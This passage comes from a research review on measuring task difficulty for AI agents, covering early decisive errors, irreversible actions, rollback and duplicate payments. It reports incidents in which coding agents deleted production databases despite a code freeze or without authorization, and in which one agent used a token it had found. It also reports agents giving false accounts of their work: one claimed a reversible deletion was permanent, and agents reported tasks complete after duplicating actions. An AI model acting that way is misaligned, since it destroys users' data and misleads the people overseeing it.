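Anthropic's language model Claude annotated the runs, and no person independently annotated the same runs using the same protocol. The researchers did compare Claude's results with existing human labels for the 88 question-answering runs. Those labels mark the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Many of these differences are reasonable. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan usually already contained the wrong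 assumption behind the step that people had labeled. When it chose a later one, the agents had usually repaired the labeled error, and a different error caused the failure.

However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* itself reports that the best of six leading models found the first mistake in under a third of the runs that people had annotated for *Locating Hidden Failures*. The 0.18 figure is therefore rough, and asking for the earliest fault pushes it toward the start. But the human annotations also place first mistakes early. In three groups of runs, with each run 20 to 200 steps long, the median first mistake came at step 14, at step 7, and between steps 2 and 3.

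Sometimes no agent produced the final answer. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the harness then printed its own answer. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those 25 failures.

### The decisive error in coding tasks

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a larger study of coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that the first error comes early. But that study records when the decisive error occurs, which is the error that determines the eventual failure and may not be the first. The researchers combined seven models with three harnesses and collected 1,794 usable runs on 89 command-line tasks. Of these runs, 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Claude drafted the labels, and two people then checked each failed run and decided every final label.

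They marked the decisive error, the point of lock-in (after which the agent never recovered), and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | 12 |
| First visible sign | 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The time for recovery was usually even shorter than the table suggests. Within a run, the median gap between error and lock-in was one step, although about a fifth of the failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

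In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the right folder and wrote every page in the wrong one. It found out at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

The labels place lock-in at step 6 of this run. The agent could presumably still have rescued the run at step 23 by moving the finished pages into the repository, but it didn't. Lock-in at a step means that the run did not recover afterward, even if it could have.

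In 57.9% of failures, the agent already had the information it needed and ignored, forgot or misread it. A gap in knowledge caused 24.0%. One agent had to create a shared folder and tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but it wasn't installed. The agent then ran a command to create the folder without sudo, joined to a second command that used sudo to add a group of users and would run only if the first worked. The only error message was about sudo, so the first command must have worked. The agent nevertheless concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else.

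82% of the failed runs kept going after lock-in, often because the agent was repairing the wrong problem. Much of a failed run's length can therefore come after its outcome is settled, as in the renamed-account run, and counting those steps would greatly overstate the run's decision depth.

The decisive errors were much easier to see in hindsight. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs without knowing how they ended, it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

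Agents can also go wrong late. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analyzed 16,758 software repair runs. For two of the three kinds of agent they studied, 60–69% of failures came after the agent had reached the right code. Most of these agents' failures were therefore not caused by failing to find the code. An earlier mistake could still have caused them, since an agent can reach the right file with a false assumption about what to change.

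### How early would failures come anyway?

Fatal errors would tend to come early even if every part of a run mattered equally. Suppose that the risk of a fatal error is the same throughout a run, and that an agent completes a share s of its runs. The chance of getting a fraction m of the way without a fatal error is then sᵐ, and half of all fatal errors come before the point

$$m = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)}{\ln s}$$

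| Success rate | Median position of the fatal error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 34% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 2% | 0.17 |

If the risk of a decisive error is constant throughout a run, the median error always falls in the first half, because an agent that fails early can't fail again later. The coding agents succeeded in 34% of their runs, so a constant risk would put the median 0.37 of the way through the run. The actual median was roughly 7/27, or 0.26. Variation between tasks could account for the difference, because hard tasks supply most of the failures, and at a 10% success rate a constant risk would put the median at 0.26.

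If risk were constant, a fault 0.18 of the way through would imply a success rate of only 2–3%, so constant risk is a less convincing explanation for the multi-agent runs. But failed runs tend to continue after the fatal error, which makes the error look earlier. In the renamed-account run, the agent sent its message around action 17 of 98, or 0.17 of the way through. If it had given up after ten turns of waiting, the same message would have come 0.63 of the way through.

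Early errors are weak evidence that a few early choices settle a run, because they could also come from a long chain of equally risky decisions, most of which the agent never reached. Repeated runs of METR's tasks also gave no evidence that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on.

### Choices taken from real runs

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the important choices in a run. They call a point in a run a decision fork if several directions were open and one led to a better outcome. They found forks by comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same task to see where the two diverged, and by finding runs in which an agent tried one approach, saw it fail, and succeeded with another.

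In one software task, for example, an agent had to add a server's sign-in settings to a program's configuration. One attempt copied the five settings by name and passed. The other copied the whole block of data containing them, along with two status fields, and failed a hidden test that required an exact match.

Pan and colleagues used runs that METR had released, 2,677 on software tasks and 1,132 on AI research tasks. A model proposed 4,657 forks, and the researchers kept 502 after removing those that had weak evidence or an answer that was obvious from the wording. They showed 14 models the task, the record up to the fork, and the two options. Each model answered every question twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time, and had to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged over the software and research questions.

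Another model graded how far ahead one would have to see before the right option became clear.

| What makes the right option clear | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several hints already in the record | 219 | 42.9% |
| The result of the next step | 56 | 31.5% |
| More work, such as a completed test | 69 | 21.0% |

About three-quarters of the forks could be decided correctly without later information, which fits the finding that agents often fail when they already have the evidence they need. But the share may be too high, because the grading model had access to the right answers, and hints look clearer in hindsight.

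Thinking for longer before choosing didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2% over all questions at its lowest reasoning setting and 56.0% at its highest. If the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet, an agent may do better to run a quick test than to keep reasoning. A wrong choice may also do little harm if the next step exposes it.

Not all of the forks were early. In the software runs, a typical fork came after 35 to 47 entries in the record, counting messages and commands separately. Pan and colleagues only included forks with enough earlier context to make a fair question, so their method probably missed some of the earliest choices. The forks also didn't all decide the outcome. At 330 of the 502, the agent took the worse direction and still completed the task, though the mistake wasted effort and perhaps lowered the chance of success.

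Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the choices by giving a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, 41 software tasks with and without notes on which direction to take at each fork. Its success rate was 14.6% without the notes and 39.0% with them. The software forks came from 158 tasks and averaged about 2.5 per task, so advice on a few choices per task more than doubled the success rate.

This is stronger evidence than any count of errors in failed runs, because the researchers intervened instead of judging afterward what had mattered. But the notes supplied knowledge as well as judgment. With the sign-in settings, for example, the agent could learn from a note what a hidden test would accept, which it might otherwise have had no way to find out. And 61% of the attempts failed even with correct advice at every known fork, so those tasks must also have required other decisions or better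 execution.

### Accurate steps and completed tasks

Many of an agent's decisions are easier than these forks. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested which decisions can be left to a fast model that assigns a probability to each option without writing out its reasoning. The study ran 30 models, including ordinary language models, on a shared set of 92,125 questions from public sources and 138 interactive environments, such as web shopping, coding and driving.

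In judging a given input, such as whether a message was a phishing attempt, the best fast model was right 73.0% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap language model answering without reasoning, scored 71.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning, scored 81.1% at about 70 times Luna's cost. The best fast models came closest to the best language models at filtering, ranking, retrieval and dialogue. They did worse at forecasting, where the best of them scored 48.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.6%. A fast model could therefore handle many routine steps of a long run, but it would probably do badly at decisions that require foresight.

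The difficulty of a decision doesn't determine how much it affects the outcome, though. Chen and colleagues also tested models on 3,481 individual steps from recorded agent runs, then let them act in the interactive environments. The four models below answered nearly every question in both tests.

| Model | Individual steps correct | Interactive tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.9% | 26.2% |
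| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 68.1% | 21.7% |
| DiffusionGemma-26B-A4B | 68.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 5.7% |

(Chen and colleagues highlight three models that tied at 67.8% on individual steps and completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of the tasks. Two of those models left about 13% of the step questions unanswered, which counted as errors, so the tie is partly an artifact.)

The best of these four models completed more than four times as many tasks as the worst. If every step mattered equally and every error were fatal, all four would complete nearly the same share of tasks. That share would be very small, since 68% accuracy per step gives only a 2% chance of getting ten steps right.

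Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate, because a wrong action changes everything the model sees afterward. That may explain why success rates are low, but not why they differ between models with the same error rate. Those models may make their errors at different points, or some may recover better. Part of the gap could also arise because the recorded steps and the interactive environments cover different tasks. Either way, an agent's average step accuracy is a poor guide to whether it gets the important steps right.

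### Chances to notice a mistake

Two choices ruined the renamed-account run, but the agent could have recovered on any of the 81 waiting turns by rereading the chat, seeing who had received its message, and writing to the real Alex. So each of those turns was arguably a consequential decision.

The agent had 81 chances to notice the same mistake but needed to take only one, so they do not add 81 to the decision depth. They do add some depth, because once the message had gone to the wrong person, the agent had to notice the problem, work out its cause and repair it, in that order. If those decisions count, the depth of a run is greater than its number of original mistakes.

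The predicted success rate depends heavily on how the decisions combine. In the database migration, suppose the agent chooses a bad matching rule 20% of the time and its check misses a bad rule half the time. If the agent repairs every bad rule it notices, and nothing else goes wrong, it succeeds 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, of the time, because a poor check does no harm when the rule is good. If both decisions had to be right, it would succeed 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the time.

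Extra chances to notice a mistake help less when the agent holds the same false belief each time, and dozens of chances may then be little better than one. If the agent in the chat had had an independent 5% chance of noticing its mistake on each waiting turn, it would have been 98% likely to notice within 81 turns. Instead, it seems to have started each turn believing that Alex had the message. A single run isn't enough to establish the odds, but many of the multi-agent runs failed similarly, with agents basing new plans on an old belief.

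Noticing errors matters for success. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful coding runs recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible error signal (74% and 72%), but the agent responded before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

Part of that gap results from how the comparison is defined. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent can respond at any point in the run. In failed runs, the first visible sign typically came after lock-in, when a response no longer counted.

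### The decisions that went right

Failed runs alone can't show how many decisions an agent must get right to succeed. If an agent goes wrong at the second of ten consequential decisions, the record may not show the eight that would have followed. In 34 of the 95 multi-agent runs, the annotator found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure, so at least two things had to go right in those tasks, and possibly many more.

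Successful runs contain the missing decisions, but correct choices are hard to spot. When an agent enters the right folder at step 2, the command looks no more important than the ones around it. A reader can see that it mattered only by comparing the run with one in which the agent chose differently.

The paired attempts in *The Tasteful Agent* provide such comparisons, but only where an agent sometimes chooses well and sometimes badly. If the agent always makes the right choice, or always the wrong one, its attempts don't diverge there and the method finds no fork. The method would therefore find fewer forks in a more reliable model's attempts, even if the tasks still depended on the same decisions.

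## How much do irreversible actions matter?

Deleting the old column in the database migration takes one command. If the agent runs it too early in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, it can reload the copy and lose a few minutes. On the live system, which has no backup, the same mistake ends the task. Human time and the numbers of agent steps and consequential decisions are the same in both cases.

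### A model with irreversible actions

Suppose that a task has n steps and that the agent makes an error on each one with probability e. If the step is reversible, the agent repairs the error before the task ends with probability r. If the step is one of k irreversible actions, the error is fatal. A reversible step therefore ruins the task with probability e(1 − r), and an irreversible one with probability e. If the steps are independent, the success rate is

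$$P = \big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^{\,n-k}\,(1-e)^{k}$$

Consider two tasks that each take a person four hours and an agent 30 steps. One has no irreversible actions, and the other has five, such as payments to five suppliers. The agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps.

| Share of reversible errors repaired | Success with k = 0 | Success with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 21% |
| Half | 47% | 41% |
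| 90% | 86% | 68% |
| 99% | 99% | 76% |

An agent that never repairs its errors does equally well on both tasks. The gap between the tasks grows as the agent repairs more errors, and success on the second task can never exceed 0.95⁵, or 77%. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, one irreversible action carries about as much risk as 1/(1 − r) reversible steps. When r is 90%, that is ten steps, so the five payments make the second task about as risky as a reversible task of 76 steps. If an agent's time horizon grows because it gets better at repairing mistakes in a sandbox, the growth will overstate its progress on tasks like the second one.

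The model underestimates the success rate of agents that know which actions are irreversible, since they can check more carefully before taking them. If an extra check catches four out of five errors before a payment goes out, the error rate on payments falls from 5% to 1%. If the agent recovers from 90% of its other errors, success on the second task rises from 68% to 84%, almost the same as on the first.

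The model is also too optimistic because an irreversible action can be correct in itself and still make an earlier mistake permanent. In the migration, deleting the column does this if the matching rule was bad. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of noticing the bad rule at each later step. It has a 41% chance of noticing in time if it deletes the column five steps after choosing the rule, and an 88% chance if it waits 20 steps. One irreversible action early in a task can therefore do more harm than several at the end.

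### What it takes to undo an action

People call an action irreversible in at least three different situations, which have different consequences for an agent.

| Situation | Example | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | Emailing a customer's details to the wrong person | The recipient has read them |
| Only someone else can undo it | Deleting files that only the hosting company can restore | The agent has to stop and ask for help |
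| The agent can undo it at a cost | Charging a customer twice, then refunding one charge | The customer is short of money for a few days |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed a five-level scale along these lines, with extra levels for actions that change nothing and actions that the agent can reverse exactly. An agent can reverse an action exactly only if someone has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup can provide the record, but it can't make a public message private again.

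Restoring the earlier state can also do new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Loading the saved copy erased the other person's work every time, while a procedure that merged the versions kept it. In another test, an agent created a database table by mistake, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted that person's row.

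The same action can be reversible on one computer and not on another, which makes k harder to count. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Their draft list labels 115 of 536 agent tools as irreversible. But when Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI, only 75 ratings matched the list, and most of the others were more severe. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

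### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

A harness can save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's record and sometimes of the files it is working on. If the run goes wrong, the harness can load an earlier checkpoint and the agent continues from there. Loading it does not change anything on other people's computers, so, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* puts it, "a sent message stays sent." The restored agent also has no record of sending the message, so it may send it again.

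*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring a checkpoint can repeat a payment. An agent transfers $500 to Bob under a new reference number, and then the program crashes. The harness restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The language model writes the request again but makes up a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total. A conventional program would resend the identical request, and the bank would recognize the reference number and ignore the duplicate.

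Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. All ten runs restored from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The checkpoint always came before the payment, so the test shows how the error happens but not how often. However, the researchers also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

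A lost reply can cause the same error without any restart. If a request to charge a customer times out, the agent doesn't know whether the charge went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in this situation across six simulated services and compared their actions with a record of every completed action. When the agent could look up what had happened, the leading models almost always did so, and they repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the lookup showed nothing, and in 56% of runs the leading models tried again and both requests went through. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of their runs.

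Li proves that an agent that relies on checking and retrying will sometimes duplicate an action, however carefully it checks, unless it knows the longest possible delay. A better solution is an idempotency key, a reference number that the service accepts only once. When every service offered such keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, since "a refunded double charge was still charged." In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

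*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents complete tasks with how well they recover from faults. Two small open models completed 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the service carried out a request but its confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. A harness that retried after every error duplicated an action in 53% of trials. The models are far from the best available, and the retry rule caused many of the duplicates. On the three test tasks whose services honored idempotency keys, the same models produced no duplicates when they used the keys. Whether a lost confirmation ruins a task can therefore depend more on the service than on the agent, and neither human working time nor a count of decisions reflects that difference.

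### Checkpoint and rollback systems

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews a group of 2026 systems that try to make agents' actions recoverable. Several work inside an environment that the harness controls. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's record and its environment to the same moment, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. REVISE reruns only the parts of a workflow that a change has invalidated. This kind of recovery has limits even when nothing has left the sandbox. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs, because most of the others would have repeated the same faulty plan or instructions.

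Other systems deal with actions that reach the outside world. Cordon holds outgoing actions in a queue and checks them together before releasing any. Planarian records an offsetting action for every remote change and runs those actions during a rollback, so the rollback works only if they exist and succeed. ACRFence, which Zheng and colleagues propose, would log irreversible actions. If a restored agent tried to repeat a payment, ACRFence would return the old receipt instead of paying again. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem but have not yet evaluated ACRFence.

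None of these systems can take back an action that an outside service has already carried out. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments and deletions was even rarer.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, says that Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days. Lemkin had told it not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The project was also under a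 "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that it replied, when Lemkin questioned it, that it had acted without authorization.

The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion was permanent, which was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The engineer Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got the data back, while the interview article credits Replit with recovering it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently even though the deletion was reversible.

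The commands that deleted the data were presumably a tiny fraction of nine days' work. In a case from April 2026, the exact number is known because the hosting company, Railway, published the deletion request. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an agent made by Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to tell Railway to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. With that one request, PocketOS lost access to the database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

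Neither the agent nor PocketOS could undo the deletion, but Railway could. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered all the data, although the OECD's incident summary still lists significant data loss. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but requests sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour window to those requests within days, so the same command issued a week later would have been reversible.

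Some losses are harder to repair. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The deletion erased months of work, and the show couldn't air.

Neither database deletion was part of the agent's assignment, so a count of the irreversible actions the task required would have been zero. The danger came from what the agent's permissions allowed it to do. The chance of a destructive mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent with full access to a live system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one at each step, the risk is 0.3% over a 30-step task and 39% over 5,000 steps. Step count may therefore be a good measure of this risk, even though it is a poor measure of how hard a task is.

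### What time-horizon tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues included "irreversible mistake availability" among their 16 messiness factors. A task qualified if a fairly weak practitioner had a more than 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowered their maximum possible score. Another factor was whether the agent would have difficulty returning to the starting state. Each extra messiness point lowered success by about 8 percentage points relative to the prediction from task length. This figure is an average over all 16 factors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of irreversibility.

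This definition covers a permanent loss of points, not damage to anything outside the test. A run in which the agent wipes the whole machine counts the same as any other failure. The tasks also involve no cooperation or competition with other people or agents, so no colleague can receive a misdirected message or lose work to a rollback. Similarly, in 92 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, no action touched a shared or outside system.

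The measured human times probably also leave out some precautions. A person working on a live database makes a backup, rereads the command and perhaps asks a colleague to check it. Someone attempting the same task in a test environment, with a bonus for speed, has less reason to do any of this, so the measured time may be shorter than the work would take where mistakes are permanent.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks underrepresent work that requires very high reliability. A few irreversible actions are enough to require it. If an agent must get five such actions all right 99% of the time, its error rate per action can be no more than 0.2%, and a 50% time horizon is of little use for estimating error rates that low.

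### Stakes and difficulty

One could object that irreversibility measures the consequences of a mistake, not the difficulty of a task. Deleting a column takes the same skill whether or not a backup exists. Waghmare and Sufi also treat reversibility as separate from severity, since an action may do serious harm before the agent offsets it.

The objection fails when trial and error is the agent's main method. Suppose the agent's first choice of matching rule in the migration is right 40% of the time. If it can try a rule on a copy of the database, reliably see whether it worked and choose again independently, it has a 92% chance of finding a good rule within five attempts. If it must apply its first choice to the live data, its chance is 40%. The lack of a copy makes the task harder by any definition based on success rates.

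Some agents are designed to rely on undoing their actions. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool for abandoning a failing approach and returning to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The instructions describe this as usually more efficient than patching a bad run. An agent that does well this way could do much worse in a live system, where the damage would remain even though the agent had learned from it.

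High stakes don't make an action harder if the agent would get it right on the first attempt anyway. Sending a finished report to 10,000 customers is no harder than sending it to one colleague, though a mistake in it would do far more harm. A reversible action can also have high stakes. PocketOS got all its data back, but the car rental businesses that relied on its software still went 30 hours without it.

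## Could decision depth be measured instead of human time?

To count consequential decisions, researchers have to compare what an agent did with what it might have done. In a sandbox, they can do this by saving the state of a run, changing one action and letting the agent finish from there. Several training methods from 2026 already do this, but to improve agents rather than to measure tasks.

### A definition

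Let s be everything that could affect the rest of a run, including the files, the record the model sees and the remaining token budget. Let Q(s, a) be the chance that the agent completes the task if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. If a is the action it actually took, the decision is consequential when

$$\max_{a' \in A(s)} \big|\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\,\big| > \delta$$

Here A(s) is the set of plausible alternatives and δ is a threshold, such as 10 percentage points.

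The alternatives have to be plausible because an agent could ruin almost any task at any step by deleting all its files, and counting that option would make every step consequential. One solution is to count only actions that the agent would sometimes choose. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws each alternative from the model's own probabilities, excludes the action the model took, and skips steps where the model is nearly certain.

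Measuring decision depth also requires a test of whether one decision depends on another. A later decision depends on an earlier one if changing the earlier choice changes the later options or which of them is better. A change in the size of the later gap isn't enough, because a fatal mistake reduces every later gap to zero. Decision depth is the number of decisions in the longest chain of such dependencies.

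### What the reruns cost

To estimate a gap, one restores the saved state, has the agent finish the task many times with each option, and subtracts one success rate from the other. This works only if the restored copy behaves like the original. Li and colleagues checked this by rerunning their candidate training tasks three times, after which 3,472 tasks remained. Tasks that depend on a live website or a colleague's inbox would fail this check.

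Starting from a saved state also saves money, because the reruns can share the work done before the decision (*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, 2026). Twenty reruns from the middle of a 30-step run take 315 steps, including the 15 they share, compared with 600 for twenty complete runs.

Here are invented results for six steps of the database migration, in a run where the agent chose well:

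| Step | Action taken | Alternative | Success after action taken | Success after alternative | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Match customers by account number | Match them by email address | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 7 | Keep the newest phone number | Keep the most common one | 72% | 60% | 12 |
| 10 | Write to both places during the changeover | Write only to the new table | 75% | 50% | 25 |
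| 14 | Write the script in Python | Write it in SQL | 75% | 73% | 2 |
| 22 | Compare some customers with their old orders | Look only for missing numbers | 78% | 76% | 2 |
| 28 | Delete the column after the software has switched over | Delete it before | 80% | 35% | 45 |

Four of these decisions count as consequential at a threshold of 10 points, three at 15 and two at 30. The check at step 22 doesn't count at any of these thresholds, because the agent had chosen a good matching rule, which left little for the check to catch. If the agent had matched customers by email address, it might succeed 55% of the time after a good check and 5% after a poor one, a gap of 50 points. The count therefore has to be averaged over several runs, including some that went wrong earlier.

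Twenty reruns of each option can be enough to detect a large gap in success rates. If 14 of 20 reruns succeed with one matching rule and 6 of 20 with the other, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 68 points. Measuring a gap to within 10 points takes about 192 reruns of each option. Testing one alternative at all 30 steps at that precision would take 11,520 reruns. Each rerun covers about half the task on average, so the total equals nearly 6,000 full runs.

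Testing an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, costs $350 to $500 on average, or at most $1 per task, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026). At $1 per run, counting the decisions in the migration would cost about $6,000 for one agent, while six ordinary runs would cost $6. Finding the chains would add 3,840 reruns, because five decisions form ten pairs, and each pair would need 192 reruns of each of the two later options after the earlier choice is changed.

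Testing fewer steps reduces the computing required. Li and colleagues test at most four steps per run, favoring those where the model is uncertain and those that change files. They rerun one alternative once at each of these steps. Even so, training took 71% more computing time than the standard method for the same number of ordinary runs. Given the same amount of time, the agent trained with reruns completed 41.7% of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for the agent trained with the standard method.

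One rerun per step can be enough for training, where errors average out over thousands of runs, but it is far too few for measurement. If two options succeed 70% and 30% of the time, a single run of each will produce a tie 42% of the time and favor the worse option 9% of the time. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in their own data, which is the broadest set of such comparisons. They tried every permitted type of action (asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one) at 1,036 points in simulated tasks and recorded one outcome per action, 3,115 in total.

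Having a model read the record and mark the important steps would take much less work, but importance can be hard to judge by reading. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed one document at a time from the ten that a search agent saw, then replayed the rest of the run. A document's usefulness when scored on its own did not predict the effect of removing it. People are good at judging which option was better once they know how a decision turned out. Two reviewers for Pan and colleagues saw the outcomes of 100 decision forks, and 170 of their 172 clear verdicts agreed with the benchmark's labels. But they did not judge how much the choice had changed the chance of success.

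### The count changes with the agent

Suppose two agents face a choice where the wrong option makes the task fail unless the agent later repairs the mistake, and nothing else can go wrong. The weaker agent repairs it 20% of the time and the stronger one 95%. Choosing wrong therefore lowers the weaker agent's chance of success by 80 points and the stronger agent's by 5, so only the weaker agent faces a consequential decision. If an even stronger agent never considers the wrong option, it has no plausible alternative to test.

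The measure therefore changes with the ability it is supposed to measure. If METR expressed each agent's horizon in that agent's own decisions, the same tasks would count as shorter as agents improved, which could hide much of the progress.

The harness affects the count in the same way. If it runs the tests automatically after each edit, the agent repairs more mistakes and the gaps shrink. A token limit has the opposite effect near the end of a run, when the agent has too few tokens left for a repair.

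The decision count also depends on how the agent's work is divided into actions. The matching rule and the rule for conflicting numbers count as two decisions if the agent writes them in separate steps, but as one if it writes the whole migration script in a single step. In *TextAtari* (2025), language agents play video games from text descriptions for up to 100,000 steps, while the median in most agent benchmarks is about 10 steps. Few of those moves would change the outcome by 10 points, so the threshold removes much of the difference, but it can't separate choices combined in one step.

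*The Horizon Gap*, by Chen and colleagues, treats the count of consequential decisions as a property of the task. For that to be true, researchers would have to use the same reference agent, harness and threshold for every task. The reference agent would also have to succeed sometimes. If it always fails, every gap is zero, and the hardest tasks appear to contain no consequential decisions. Replacing it with a newer agent would change every count.

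*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls a task long-horizon if the outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't count decisions, so it can't rank two tasks that both qualify.

### Delay before feedback

Another possible measure is how long an agent has to wait to find out whether an action was right. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a related idea in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra's "effective horizon length", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. The unit is "subjective seconds", or time at the model's own pace.

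In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave examples of how long a learner may act before it gets feedback. A model that predicts text gets feedback after each word. A model that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and one that solves hard math problems may work for an hour before checking the answer. An animal whose only feedback is whether it reproduces has to live for years to get it.

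Cotra separated this delay from noise. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its guesses needs more images, but it can process them in parallel. Making coffee takes several actions that have to happen in order, even if the feedback at the end is perfect. Rewarding intermediate steps shortens the delay. By Cotra's account, models trained on Atari games in 2015 were in effect optimizing over only the next 7 seconds, while by 2020 models trained on Dota and StarCraft were optimizing over the next 5 to 10 minutes.

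Effective horizon length was meant to estimate how much training an agent needs, not how difficult a task is for a finished agent. AI Futures Project connects the two by arguing that agents struggle with long tasks because they trained mostly on short ones that were easy to grade. Long tasks take more time to practice. For example, a billion ten-hour games would take ten billion hours. On this account, an agent could fail a long task with few consequential decisions just because it had little practice at such tasks. AI Futures Project acknowledges that METR's time horizon descends more directly from Ngo's proposal than from Cotra's.

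For a single task, one could measure the time between an action and the first result that shows whether it was right. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a task with a long delay, in which the agent had to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer without clicking anything. The agent wrote a file with dozens of settings, and the installation then took 30 to 60 minutes. If a setting was missing, the installer opened a window and waited for a click, and the task failed. By contrast, an agent that ports the billing program can run the tests after every file.

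Delay probably affects success, since the models that Pan and colleagues tested were worst at forks where the deciding evidence came latest. Fast, easy checks may also allow much longer horizons. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AIs would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version suspected that part of the effect comes from how people define length. For example, several people looking for security flaws can search different places at once, so the true horizon might be days or a week instead of months.

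### Five measures compared

| Measure | Known before the run? | Independent of the agent? | Predicts failure? | Comparable across fields? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Yes, if people have done the task or can estimate it | Yes | Well over a wide range of software tasks, poorly in some other fields | The unit is the same, but the difficulty of an hour varies |
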